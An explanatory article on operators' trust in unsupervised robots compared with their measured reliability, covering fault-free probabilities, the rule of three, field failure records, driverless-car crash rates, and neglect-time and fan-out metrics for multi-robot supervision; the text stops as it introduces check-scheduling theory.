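# Human trust in unsupervised robots and how it compares with their reliability

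## What it means to leave a robot unsupervised

An autonomous robot is a machine that carries out all or part of a task with little or no human intervention. A person, called the operator or supervisor, is still responsible for its work. The operator starts the robot, checks on it from time to time, and intervenes if something has gone wrong, for example by correcting its route, stopping it, or driving it out by remote control. The unsupervised interval is the time between one check and the next.

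It is hard to choose how long to leave a robot between checks. An operator who looks every minute saves almost no effort compared with driving the robot by hand, while one who looks once a shift may find that it has been stuck against a fallen pipe for six hours. The interval should depend on how often the robot fails, but in practice it depends on how often the operator believes it fails, how busy they are, what the site rules require and whether they can check on the robot at all. Engineers measure the failures as reliability, and psychologists have studied operators' beliefs about them, which they call trust, for about fifty years.

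### From hand control to no contact

At one end of the range are robots that need an operator's constant attention. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *New robot swabbing technology trialled for the first time at Sellafield* describes a trial at that nuclear site in north-west England in which software turned an operator's hand movements into real-time commands for a robot's arm. The robot, a four-legged Spot from the American firm Boston Dynamics, swabbed a surface on which blue chalk stood in for contamination. The arm can't be left unsupervised because it moves only in response to the operator's hand.

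An operator can give up more control as a robot does more of the work. In *Trusted Autonomy Between Humans and Robots*, Nahavandi (2017) distinguishes human-in-the-loop machines, which work for a while and then halt until they receive a command, from human-on-the-loop machines, which continue to the end of the task unless the person monitoring them overrides them. If the person's attention wanders, a human-in-the-loop machine loses time waiting for a command, while a human-on-the-loop machine keeps going and may drive off a ledge.

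Neither label specifies how often a person checks on the robot. When one person supervises several robots, continuous watching becomes periodic checking, even if nobody planned it. In the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics contest run by the US military's research agency, teams had 60 minutes to map unknown spaces and find objects in them. The rules allowed one operator per team, and most teams sent in more than four robots. Staniaszek, Flatscher and colleagues write in *AutoInspect* that the operators had a very high mental load and that the robots' access to their attention was strictly controlled.

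A Spot robot spent 35 days of early 2024 in the hall of the Joint European Torus (JET), a fusion reactor in Oxfordshire, walking inspection rounds at 11:00 and 15:00. The UK Atomic Energy Authority, which runs the site, wanted to know whether such rounds could replace human inspections (*Autonomous robot paves the way for future fusion maintenance*). *AutoInspect* (2024), a paper on the same system, reports 81 missions and 16 interventions, ten of them minor. The longest period without a more serious one was 15 days. Five of the six more serious interventions were needed because a process manager on the users' side sometimes shut down all the robot's software when operators reconnected to it.

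A supervisor can also stop watching and wait for the robot to request help. The robots of the STRANDS project, which worked in offices and a care home, sent such requests when their own recovery routines failed. Staniaszek and colleagues report that the robots operated for 104 days over 43 runs, the longest lasting 28 days. This arrangement requires much less of the supervisor's attention, but it works only if the robot detects that it is in trouble and its message gets through. For example, a robot with a wrong position estimate sends no request if the estimate passes the robot's own tests.

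The least supervised robots have no contact with their operators for long stretches. Autosub Long Range, a robot submarine, has a range of 2,000 km and runs missions of several weeks. The National Oceanography Centre's *What Are Autonomous Underwater Vehicles?* explains that communication under water is so limited that these vehicles must handle unexpected events without human help. According to the same page, the programme's first unaccompanied mission happened by accident off Florida, when the vehicle outran its support boat.

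### Why hazardous sites stretch the interval

At some sites, it is hard to check on a robot and even harder to rescue it. The Oxford Robotics Institute's *Exploring hazardous environments with mobile robots* points out that radiation can disable a robot, and that even an undamaged one can become radioactive and endanger the people who handle it. Anyone who walks in to free a stuck robot is exposed to the radiation that the site bought the robot to keep people away from. The institute developed an algorithm that estimates where the hazards are and picks routes from which the robot can always get back to its starting point. Its researchers tested the algorithm on a Spot robot in a large artificial cavern with simulated radiation.

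Rock blocks radio signals underground. Instructions from a person might take hours to reach a robot under the sea. A signal to Mars takes minutes, so nobody can steer a rover round a rock by watching its camera feed.

NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in February 2021, now works this way. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) plan each day's activities, but JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025) describes the rover as "on its own" once a drive starts. Its record drive, on 19 June 2025, covered 411.7 metres in about 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). On 10 December 2025, it drove for two and a half hours on a route that an AI system had planned without human route planners, as JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*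 (2026) reports. The rover was still operating in June 2026, when NASA (2026) recorded its total distance as a full marathon.

JPL says that more than 90% of the rover's driving is autonomous. *Roving on the Edge*, a paper by the operations team (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026), repeats that figure, but it also reports that up to December 2025 the rover had covered only 75% of its distance in the mode that detects obstacles and steers round them. It had covered another 23% in a mode that simply follows a path sent by planners on Earth. The difference matters less for supervision, because nobody can step in during a drive in either mode.

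Nobody can check on the rover during a drive, so planners have it check its own progress. It compares successive camera images to measure whether its wheels are moving it forward, a technique called visual odometry, and too many failed comparisons end the drive. In late 2024 it reached ground so featureless that the comparisons kept failing, and two drives ended early. Maimone and colleagues write that for the next drive, the planners switched off the standard protection and required one successful comparison every 20 metres. They chose 20 metres because the ground there was firm and, by its design specification, the rover can still free itself after that much wheel motion without progress.

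Most intervals between checks have no such basis. Hazardous sites lengthen them by making checks difficult, and the same conditions usually make an unnoticed failure more serious, since a submarine that jams under an ice shelf may never come back. A long interval there is therefore weak evidence that anyone considers the robot reliable enough to be left alone for that long.

### Trust, reliance and what the robot deserves

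Lee and See (2004) write in *Trust in Automation* that trust "supplants supervision when direct observation becomes impractical". Applied to robots, their definition of trust is a person's attitude that the robot will help them achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they are exposed to loss. By this definition, someone with nothing at stake may have an opinion about the robot but neither trusts nor distrusts it.

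Reliance is what the person does, such as leaving the robot alone or following it. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, using a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, an operator has seen the robot climb a certain staircase twenty times (a belief), feels confident about it (trust), plans to leave it for an hour (an intention) and leaves it (reliance). Any of these steps can fail to lead to the next. A phone call or a site rule that somebody must watch could keep the operator from leaving, even if they trust the robot.

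In 1995, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor that party. This was the most widely used definition at the time of Lee and See's review. Some researchers instead treat trust as the risky behaviour itself. Lee and See object that this confuses trust with everything else that affects behaviour, such as workload and operators' confidence in their own skill. Their objection seems right, so a log of how often an operator checked a robot is a record of reliance, and we can't infer trust from it without knowing what else affected the operator's behaviour that day.

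People sometimes trust automation without relying on it. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but don't have enough time to engage it.

In the reverse case, people depend completely on a robot they have little confidence in. In 2020 researchers with CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, deployed a drifting robotic instrument called an Argo float near Antarctica's Totten Glacier. It drifted off course and sank beneath an ice shelf, and the researchers "feared the worst", they write in an essay quoted in Gizmodo's *Tiny Robot Lost Under Antarctic Ice for 8 Months Comes Back*. After eight months under the ice, it surfaced with the first line of ocean measurements from beneath an East Antarctic ice shelf. "We got lucky," the oceanographer Steve Rintoul says in CSIRO's *Robot float survives Antarctic ice* (2025). This case is extreme because the researchers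 had no choice but to depend on the float while it was under the ice. In a milder case, an operator with two robots might leave the less trusted one alone because the other needs rescuing.

Trust and reliance belong to the person, while trustworthiness is a property of the robot, which Lee and See equate with its actual capability. Reliability, the part of trustworthiness that is easiest to quantify, is the probability that the robot does its task without failing for a stated time under stated conditions. The conditions matter because a success rate for a whole mission can be wrong for a particular stretch of ground. Perseverance's visual odometry has succeeded 99.83% of the time over the whole mission, according to Maimone and colleagues, but 34 of its failures, 42% of the total up to December 2025, occurred on the 75 metres of featureless ground.

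Over-trust is trust that exceeds what the robot's reliability warrants, and under-trust is trust that falls short of it. Over-trust often leads to what Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call misuse, an overreliance on automation that can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Under-trust often leads to what they call disuse, the neglect or underuse of automation, and they name false alarms as a common cause. Lee and See give an example of each. The automated navigation of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits.

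An operator can misuse a robot without over-trusting it. Lee and See expect over-trust to lead to misuse, but an operator with too many robots can also neglect one they hardly trust. Parasuraman and Riley use the term "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate without due regard for the consequences for human performance. Some of that operator's trouble probably falls under abuse.

### An inspection robot

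The following example, with invented figures, illustrates these quantities and is used from here on. A tracked robot inspects a contaminated building with a camera and a radiation meter while its operator sits outside. About every 40 minutes it needs new instructions or minor help, such as a way round a closed door, which takes the operator 5 minutes. On average once in 20 operating hours, it has a serious fault, such as a jammed track or a software hang. No alarm sounds when this happens, so the operator has to check. Each check takes one minute, and each hour the robot spends stuck and unnoticed is as bad as losing ten minutes of the operator's time.

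The 40 minutes is roughly how long the robot does useful work before it needs a person (its neglect time), and the 20 hours describes how often it has a significant breakdown (its failure rate). Requests for help come at irregular times, so an hour without one may mean that the robot is working steadily or that its track has jammed.

The ten-minute figure measures lost robot work in the same unit as the operator's attention, so the two can be compared. The figure is low, but it would be much higher if a stuck robot blocked the only corridor or sat in a radiation field until it became unusable, and the operator should then check more often.

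Suppose one operator checks this robot every ten minutes, making 48 checks in an eight-hour shift and spending 48 minutes on them. A second operator answers the robot's requests but otherwise checks it only once, at the end of the day. The first may distrust the robot or be following a site rule, while the second may trust it or be overworked. Their reasons don't change the robot's faults or the consequences of missing one. At most one of them can be close to the right interval, and both could be far off. To find out, we need to compare how long people leave a robot unsupervised with how long its record justifies.

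## Robot reliability and how much testing it takes to show it

Engineers summarize a robot's record of operating hours and failures in several ways. The most basic is the failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour of operation. The inspection robot in the example has a serious fault about once in 20 operating hours, so its failure rate is about 0.05 per hour. If that rate stays constant, its inverse is the mean time between failures, here about 20 hours. Neither figure reflects severity, so a program that hangs and restarts within a minute counts the same as a robot that never comes out of the building.

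Mean times are also awkward to compare. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, reports crashes per million miles rather than miles per crash, and explains why with an example from a research checklist. One car goes 1 million miles between crashes, compared with a benchmark of 750,000, and another goes 500,000, compared with a benchmark of 250,000. Each beats its benchmark by 250,000 miles, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second 50% fewer.

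The mission success rate is the share of missions that the robot completes. It doesn't account for their length. If two robots each complete 90% of their missions, but one's missions last ten minutes and the other's last ten hours, the first has sixty times the failure rate per hour. The success rate also depends on what counts as completing a mission. *Harness Robotic OS* (2026), the developers' own account of a four-legged robot that patrols a residential area, reports 100% success at reaching waypoints but 85% at detecting damage to public facilities. If walking the route is enough, every patrol succeeded, including any on which the robot missed damage.

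Interventions per hour or per kilometre measure how often people had to deal with a robot's problems. *Habilis-β* (2026), a paper on a model that controls robots, defines in advance what counts as an intervention during a continuous run, which typically lasts one hour. It counts any task cycle that overruns its time limit and any stop by the operator that requires outside help to recover from. Outside a laboratory, the count depends partly on the operator, because nervous operators step in sooner. The count also excludes faults that nobody notices.

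Intervention figures can also make a robot seem more ready to work unsupervised than it is. In *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025), the robots navigated by themselves for more than 80% of the distance and about 90% of the mission time, and most interventions took less than 20 seconds of manual driving. Without a safety operator there to make these short corrections, the same problems could have left a robot stuck for hours.

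### The chance of a fault-free stretch

Suppose the example robot's failure rate is constant, so that a serious fault is as likely in its fifteenth hour as in its first. The chance of a serious fault in a very short time dt, in hours, is then dt/20. The chance S of having had no serious fault so far therefore shrinks by the fraction dt/20 over each interval dt, which gives dS/dt = −S/20. Since S is 1 at the start, the chance of t hours without a serious fault is exp(−t/20).

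| Time alone | Chance of no serious fault |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 95% |
| 2 hours | 90% |
| 8 hours | 67% |
| 13.9 hours | 50% |
| 20 hours | 37% |
| 60 hours | 5% |

If a robot fails at a constant rate, an operator who takes "20 hours between failures" to mean it can be left alone for 20 hours will find it broken down nearly two times in three. Half of all runs end before 13.9 hours, but a few very long ones pull the average up to 20. To be 99% sure of finding the robot working, the operator would have to return after 12 minutes, a hundredth of the mean time. The same proportion holds at any constant rate, so a robot with a mean time of 1,000 hours between failures has a 99% chance of still working after only ten hours.

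A robot therefore cannot safely be left alone for its mean time between failures. How often to check it also depends on how much harm a missed fault would do, so 99% is not always the right standard. The example robot's faults are minor enough that checking it every 12 minutes to meet that standard would be excessive.

### What a clean record can establish

The example gives the figure of 20 hours, but a real operator has only the robot's record. That record often contains no serious faults, and the operator has to work out how unreliable the robot could still be.

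Suppose the robot has run for n hours without a fault. If its true failure rate is r, the chance of such a run is exp(−rn). To find the highest rate at which the run would still have a 5% chance, we set exp(−rn) = 0.05, which gives rn = 2.996, so r is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. The probability that this particular robot's rate is below the limit is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what we knew about the robot beforehand.

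After 20 hours without a fault, the upper limit is 3/20 faults per hour, or one every 6.7 hours. Two and a half fault-free shifts therefore can't rule out a robot that averages more than one fault per shift. About 37% of operators given the example robot, which averages one fault every 20 hours, would see no faults in the first 20 hours.

Showing that a robot has no more than one serious fault in 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 fault-free hours, which is 375 eight-hour shifts or 125 days of continuous running. If one fault occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 4,700 hours. The robot also has to be much more reliable than the claim to have a fair chance of passing. A robot with a true rate of exactly one fault in 1,000 hours completes 3,000 hours without a fault only 5% of the time, and one with a true rate of one in 10,000 hours still fails about a quarter of the time.

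Showing that a robot is unreliable takes much less time. If a robot has three serious faults in its first ten hours, an operator can rule out, at the same level of confidence, a mean time between failures longer than about 12 hours. An operator can therefore identify an unreliable robot within days, but needs more than a few months of shifts to show that a robot is extremely reliable.

Operators can also learn roughly how often common problems occur. The example robot needs instructions or minor help about 30 times in 20 operating hours, which is enough to estimate the frequency to within roughly 40%, but the same operator may know almost nothing about jammed tracks. Because this robot raises no alarm when it gets stuck, fault-free hours count only if somebody confirmed that it was working. For rare faults, the operator needs other evidence, such as the records of other robots of the same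 model, and has reason to increase the time the robot is left alone gradually as fault-free hours accumulate.

### Failure records from the field

Older ground robots failed often in the field. *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) examined 44 representative failures from 13 studies of robots for urban search and rescue and urban military operations. The mean time between failures was between 6 and 20 hours, depending on what counted as a failure. The most common physical sources of failure were the control system and the effectors, the parts that act on the robot's surroundings. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) drew on ten studies and 15 models of unmanned ground vehicle. One of the studies covered the rescue work at the World Trade Center, and another followed 13 robots in regular use for two years. Because conditions differed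 so much, a pooled range describes the field at the time better than it predicts how any one robot will behave.

Indoor robots lasted longer, although the figures depend heavily on what their developers counted. Stuede, Westermann and colleagues (2021) report in *Sobi* that the CoBot project's robots together covered more than 1,000 km, but that supervisors had to step in between runs, for example to charge them. The team's own guide robot, Sobi, could charge itself and covered 66.6 km during a 16-day trial in which it patrolled one floor of a university building in Hannover.

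Stuede and colleagues give Sobi's mean time between interventions as 56.7 hours, counting only the four interventions that the robot had not requested. Sobi also asked a supervisor for help nine times. The 56.7 hours must include time on the charging station, because Sobi spent only 71.2 hours away from it. Sobi averaged one unrequested intervention for every 17.8 hours away from the charger, or one intervention of either kind for every 5.5 hours. Someone deciding how long to leave Sobi on patrol would want the 17.8-hour figure if a supervisor can answer its messages and the 5.5-hour figure if nobody can.

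Outdoor robots still run into problems within a single mission. *Large-Scale Autonomous Gas Monitoring for Volcanic Environments* (2026) describes three missions on Mount Etna by a legged robot that locates sources of volcanic gas. The robot completed one mission without intervention. On another, its operators stepped in four times to protect the equipment: once because the navigation software overestimated the gap between two obstacles, twice because it misjudged ground covered in fine ash, and once because a slight heading error made the robot take a wrong turn towards unsafe terrain. The mission without intervention is weak evidence of reliability by itself, since even a robot that needs help on nine missions out of ten will complete the tenth alone.

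*MOSAIC* (2026) reports on a team of robots in field tests for a future lunar mission. Unplanned manual driving by the developers took up only 8.45% of the mission time, but robot downtime was 52%. Some of that downtime was waiting, such as while a robot planned its next task, but technical problems at the start kept the team's Spot inactive for 31.8% of the mission time. Water damage had disabled a scout robot, along with its automatic rock detection, in the first two days. The downtime probably explains part of the low figure for manual driving, because a stationary robot doesn't need steering.

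### Crash rates of driverless cars

Robot cars have driven far enough to set much tighter limits on their crash rate. Waymo counted 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas up to June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, separately counted Waymo's crashes. Their preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), reports 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06. Their analysis was independent of Waymo's, but the data came from the company, which supplied the mileage and described the crashes in reports that operators must file with the federal government.

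The difficult part was deciding what counted as a crash. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal records from all companies and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded, among others, events off public roads and events with the automation switched off, which left 736. They judged from each written description whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police, and answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159. These judgements are subjective, but counting every "maybe" as a crash raised the count for the cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) mentions 797 Waymo crashes in six months of federal reports, which by its account include any physical contact. Comparing that number with police statistics for human drivers would be badly misleading.

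A crash rate is also an imperfect measure of failures. It includes crashes that other people cause. Teoh and colleagues judged the Waymo car to be the main contributor, or possibly the main contributor, in 10 of the 64 crashes. It also leaves out failures such as a car blocking a junction without hitting anything. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Infobae that aggregate safety dashboards can give too little weight to unusual cases, embarrassing traffic jams and minor incidents. Waymo's cars can also request information from a human agent when they encounter something unfamiliar, so the crash rate reflects how they perform with that help available.

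Even with this much driving, there is little data once we divide it by city or look at rare outcomes. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate in Austin was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but this was based on only two crashes. Waymo reports no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in three of its areas, so we can apply the rule of three to each.

| Area | Driverless miles | Upper limit on serious-injury crashes per million miles (3/n) | Human benchmark |
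|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles record is long enough to show that the cars do better than the human benchmark. The Austin record is barely long enough, and a two-sided 95% interval, which uses 3.7 instead of 3, would put its upper limit about level with the benchmark. Atlanta's clean record is too short to show this, because human drivers would have gone the same distance without such a crash about 15% of the time. Across all five areas, the reduction in serious-injury crashes is about 95%, which Waymo describes as statistically significant. The company acknowledges that it hasn't yet driven enough miles to test for a difference in fatal crashes.

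### When the failure rate changes

All these calculations assume that future hours will resemble the recorded ones, but a track or a bearing becomes more likely to fail as it wears. A second robot might also average 20 hours between faults, but with faults that come from a part wearing out. If its failure rate rises with the square of the hours since the last replacement, its chance of running without a fault stays above 99% for the first 4.8 hours, compared with 12 minutes for the example robot. By the 20th hour, its failure rate is about twice the example robot's. An operator who became more confident with every fault-free hour would be wrong, because the risk of a fault is rising. Replacing the part on schedule addresses this, but the operator can't tell from the mean time between failures which kind of robot they have.

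A robot's fault rate changes as soon as the terrain does. Suppose the example robot has a serious fault every 40 hours on flat floors and every 4 hours on stairs, and spends a ninth of its time on stairs. Overall it has one fault every 20 hours, but its fault rate on stairs is five times that average. Perseverance's failed position checks on featureless ground are another example of terrain affecting reliability. In the forest trials, the safety operator intervened often in some parts of missions and hardly at all in others. *Building Forest Inventories* describes the times between interventions as Poisson-distributed, which is usually associated with a constant rate, but a constant rate would not concentrate interventions in particular places. *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability*, a report from Carnegie Mellon University, offers a better approach by letting the failure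 rate vary with operating conditions, so that planners can estimate the risk of a particular mission.

A software update can invalidate a robot's reliability record. A robot that works one shift a day needs more than a year to collect 3,000 hours, and few robots keep the same software for that long. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, arguing that splitting them would leave too few for firm statistics. The pooled rate is a reasonable way to judge the service as a whole, but it can't show whether the latest release is safe. Waymo assesses each release separately before putting it on the road.

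Finally, faults may share a cause. In May 2026 Waymo suspended its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix the way its cars dealt with construction zones, as Tucson.com's *Data* reports. The problem affected several cities at once, and a crash count in Phoenix would have given no warning of it, because federal data listed no Waymo incident there related to freeway construction. A single deadlock in Sobi's software caused ten program restarts in under three minutes, and the process manager at the Joint European Torus caused most of the serious interventions there.

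This limits how far an operator can shorten a test by adding robots. Ten robots can log 3,000 failure-free hours by running for 300 hours each, but that test won't expose a part that wears out after 500 hours. It is also unlikely to catch a bug that depends on the date. Such a bug could stop all ten robots on the same morning, when the operator had planned to rescue only one at a time.

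## How long a robot works before it needs a person

The example robot stops for routine help about thirty times for every serious fault, so routine stops largely determine how many robots one person can run. In the early 2000s Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and Jacob Crandall, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, developed ways to measure how long a robot keeps working between these stops.

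### Performance without attention

Neglect tolerance describes how a robot's performance declines while its user attends to something else. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) expresses it as neglect time, which is how long the user can ignore the robot before its performance drops below a minimum acceptable level. If the task is to reach a place, performance can be the speed at which the robot approaches it.

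Their example is a simple robot that accepts a direction and a distance, drives until it has covered the distance or met an obstacle, and then waits. On any one leg, the robot drives at full speed and then stops, so its performance doesn't decline gradually. Because some legs are longer than others, the average over many legs is a smooth downward curve. A point halfway down that curve can mean that the robot is still driving at full speed on half the legs and has stopped on the rest.

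The curve falls faster in more complex surroundings. For the simple robot, the curve depends on how close together the obstacles are, so a larger forest with the same spacing between trees gives the same curve. In *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface*, Crandall and Goodrich scored the complexity of mazes between 0 and 1, using the robot's sensor readings to estimate how many junctions and how much clutter it met. One maze averaged 0.373 and a visibly simpler one averaged 0.216. Because surroundings differ, a neglect time or failure rate measured in one building may not hold in another.

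Neglect time also depends on the operator's standard, since one who insists on near-peak performance has to return sooner than one who tolerates a slow robot. A longer neglect time isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot takes longer to reach its next stopping point, so its user can ignore it for longer while it gets less done.

### Measuring neglect with a second task

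Researchers can't see when a person's attention leaves a robot, so they give the person another task that occupies them for a known time. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005), Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues asked 40 students, none of whom had driven the robots before, to guide simulated robots through mazes. Students could attend to a robot for as long as they liked, but once they clicked a button to leave it, they couldn't return for a random time of up to a minute. During that time, they drove a second robot or did two-digit sums. The researchers compared the robot's progress towards its goal with the progress it would have made on the best route at top speed.

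Over 120 ten-minute sessions, the team compared three ways of controlling the robot. Students steered it with a joystick, told it what to do at the next junction, or gave it a series of points to drive to. In mazes with a complexity of 0.35, robots that followed a series of points were still at about 40% of capacity after 30 seconds without attention, while robots controlled the other two ways were at or near zero. The joystick brought a robot to its peak fastest, but students had to attend to the robot almost constantly to keep its average performance at about 30% of capacity.

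Half a minute is much shorter than the hours that Perseverance drives alone. The method should also work for longer times, but the experiment would be slow if people had to stay away from the robot for 40 minutes at a time.

Crandall and colleagues also ran the test with a real robot in a condemned building, where eight users played Tetris as their second task. The robot's performance again declined less during neglect when users gave it a series of points, but this time junction-by-junction instructions produced higher peak performance. The robot's estimate of its position was imprecise, so the points users marked on the map didn't always match the places it drove to.

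### From neglect time to fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich define robot attention demand (RAD) as the fraction of the user's time that one robot takes up:

RAD = IE / (IE + NT)

NT is the neglect time, and IE is the interaction effort, roughly the time it takes to get the robot working again. They call it effort because much of it is thinking, which is hard to time. Fan-out (FO), the number of robots one person can operate at once, is the inverse:

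FO = 1 / RAD = (IE + NT) / IE

Crandall and colleagues calculate the number of robots one user can manage as one plus the ratio of neglect time to interaction time. The ratio is the number of other robots the user can help while the original robot works alone.

The example robot works for 40 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of help, so its attention demand is 5/45, or 11%, and its fan-out is (40 + 5)/5 = 9. While one robot works, the operator can help eight others for 5 minutes each and get back just as it stops. *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) uses a slightly different formula, dividing the time a robot is active by the interaction time. This gives 40/5 = 8 if the example robot stands still while it receives help, and 45/5 = 9 if it keeps working.

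Nine robots leave the operator no slack, and the example robot stops at irregular times. If working times and help times vary randomly around their averages (with exponential distributions), a standard queueing calculation shows that about 6.6 of the nine robots are working on average. A robot that stops waits about nine minutes for the operator. Someone who wants stopped robots restarted quickly should therefore take on fewer than nine.

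The formula also assumes that every robot needs its own share of attention. Crandall and colleagues measured neglect and interaction times with 13 people, then predicted how long another 24 would take to collect nine goals with three robots each. The predictions were close in simple mazes, but in complex mazes, teams with mostly the less autonomous robots finished much faster than predicted. Their users had stationed the robots in different regions and ignored any that had no goal nearby.

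Measured fan-outs can be much lower than nine. *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of 2.30 in an urban search-and-rescue task for a robot that could plan, and 1.66 for one that couldn't. Perkins, Sevil and Johnson (2025), in *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed*, describe the state of practice as one robot per person or fewer. But their source dates from 2005, and most teams in the Subterranean Challenge gave a single operator more than four robots, so that figure seems too low for at least some expert operators.

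### What the robot can do and what the person expects

Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without any users. They placed a simulated robot in a random location, gave it a random goal, and timed how long it ran before it arrived or stopped making progress. When they compared the results with videotapes of people using the robots, the measured times were consistently too long. Users redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end. They also gave it shorter goals because they doubted that it could work out small problems.

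Olsen and Wood responded by timing the robots in use, from one command until the robot stopped making progress or received another command. These times fitted their fan-out formula better, but they depended on the user as well as the robot. Olsen and Goodrich had already noted in 2003 that users who don't trust a robot "will intervene much sooner", and had called for further study of how trust affects neglect tolerance.

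Goodrich, who helped introduce neglect time, is also a co-author of a recent objection to it. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) argue that the measure confuses how long the robot can work by itself with how long the person thinks it can. In their model, the robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and the gap between that ability and the person's estimate of it determines how far actual fan-out falls below the limit.

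*A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* describes a computer game that can measure both quantities. The player directs simulated robots one at a time to fetch keys and open locks before time runs out. At each visit, the player estimates how long the robot will work alone. The player can't watch the robots continuously, but sees countdown timers based on these estimates. In the first version, the robots travel in straight lines at a set speed, so the researchers can calculate exactly how long each will work before it needs the player. The software records how many robots are active each second, which gives the actual fan-out.

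A second version of the game adds walls, traffic and queues of commands. If a player interrupts a robot in this version, the researchers can't observe how long it would have kept working. They estimate this by adding the time it had already worked to the time it would have needed to finish its planned path. Heavy traffic can make the estimate wrong because robots may have to change their route.

Perkins and colleagues' validation study found that the two most common earlier models both overestimated fan-out and that the new one was more accurate. A follow-up, *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), confirmed the improvement in a new test setting with uncertainty from the surroundings, the robots' behaviour and the interactions. After calibration for measurement error, the new model was also bounded, unlike the older ones.

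The results support separating the two times, but they are weaker evidence of how far fan-out would fall at a real site, because the game's first version greatly simplifies the challenges real robots face, as its developers acknowledge. A player can learn a simulated robot's straight-line speed much more easily than an operator can learn to predict when a tracked robot will meet a closed door.

### Both errors on the example robot

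To see the effect of a wrong estimate, suppose thick walls block the example robot's requests for help, so the operator returns only when they expect the robot to have stopped. Each visit takes 5 minutes, and the operator takes on as many robots as the fan-out formula allows for the working time they expect. The robot always works for exactly 40 minutes if nobody interrupts it.

| Operator expects | Robots the operator takes on | Work done by each robot | Robots working on average |
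|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 | 15 of every 20 minutes | 3 |
| 40 minutes | 9 | 40 of every 45 minutes | 8 |
| 80 minutes | 17 | 40 of every 85 minutes | 8 |

The operator who expects robots to work alone for 15 minutes can run only four, because that operator keeps visiting robots that could have worked for another 25 minutes. These early visits might take less than 5 minutes. According to Olsen and Wood, an interaction includes choosing a robot, recalling its situation, deciding what it should do and giving the command, and an operator who finds the robot still working can skip the last two steps. If two visits in each 45-minute cycle took one minute each and the third took 5, each robot would need 7 minutes of the operator's time per cycle, and the operator could run about six robots.

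An operator who expects a robot to work for 80 minutes, when it actually stops after 40, leaves it idle for the other 40. With 17 robots, this operator gets as much work done as one who correctly expects 40 minutes gets from nine, because each 5-minute visit still yields 40 minutes of work. The only loss is the money spent on eight extra robots. If the site has only nine robots, about four are working at any moment. Too much trust wastes the robots' time and too little wastes the operator's, so which is worse depends on whether the site is short of machines or people.

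Better autonomy doesn't remove either error. If a software update lets the robot work for 80 minutes but the operator still returns after 15, the operator still runs four robots. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) similarly concludes from three experiments that the number of robots a person can run depends on the match between the robots' capability and how the person allocates attention, not on autonomy alone. Perkins also finds that commanding robots in groups allows larger teams but makes individual robots harder to observe and direct.

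### What neglect time leaves out

Fan-out assumes that the operator always goes to a robot that needs help. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) objects that the model behind fan-out ignores false alarms. If the example robot made one false request in each 45-minute cycle and the operator spent a minute on it, the robot would take up 6 minutes of the operator's time instead of 5, and fan-out would drop from 9 to 7.5.

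Rare serious faults matter more but barely affect the figures. If the operator can fix the example robot's serious fault in 5 minutes, counting it as a 31st stop in 20 operating hours reduces the average neglect time from 40 minutes to 38.7 and fan-out from 9 to 8.7.

An operator with eight robots working throughout an eight-hour shift should expect about three serious faults, but won't find them by responding only to requests. A jammed robot sends no requests, so it reduces the operator's workload. If the operator estimates neglect time from the gaps between requests, the jammed robot will appear to need the least attention.

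## How often a supervisor should check

The operator has to make some checks on a schedule to find jammed robots. In 1970 Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked how long the supervisor of an automatic process should wait between checks. Checking more often uses more time or money but helps the supervisor avoid acting on old information.

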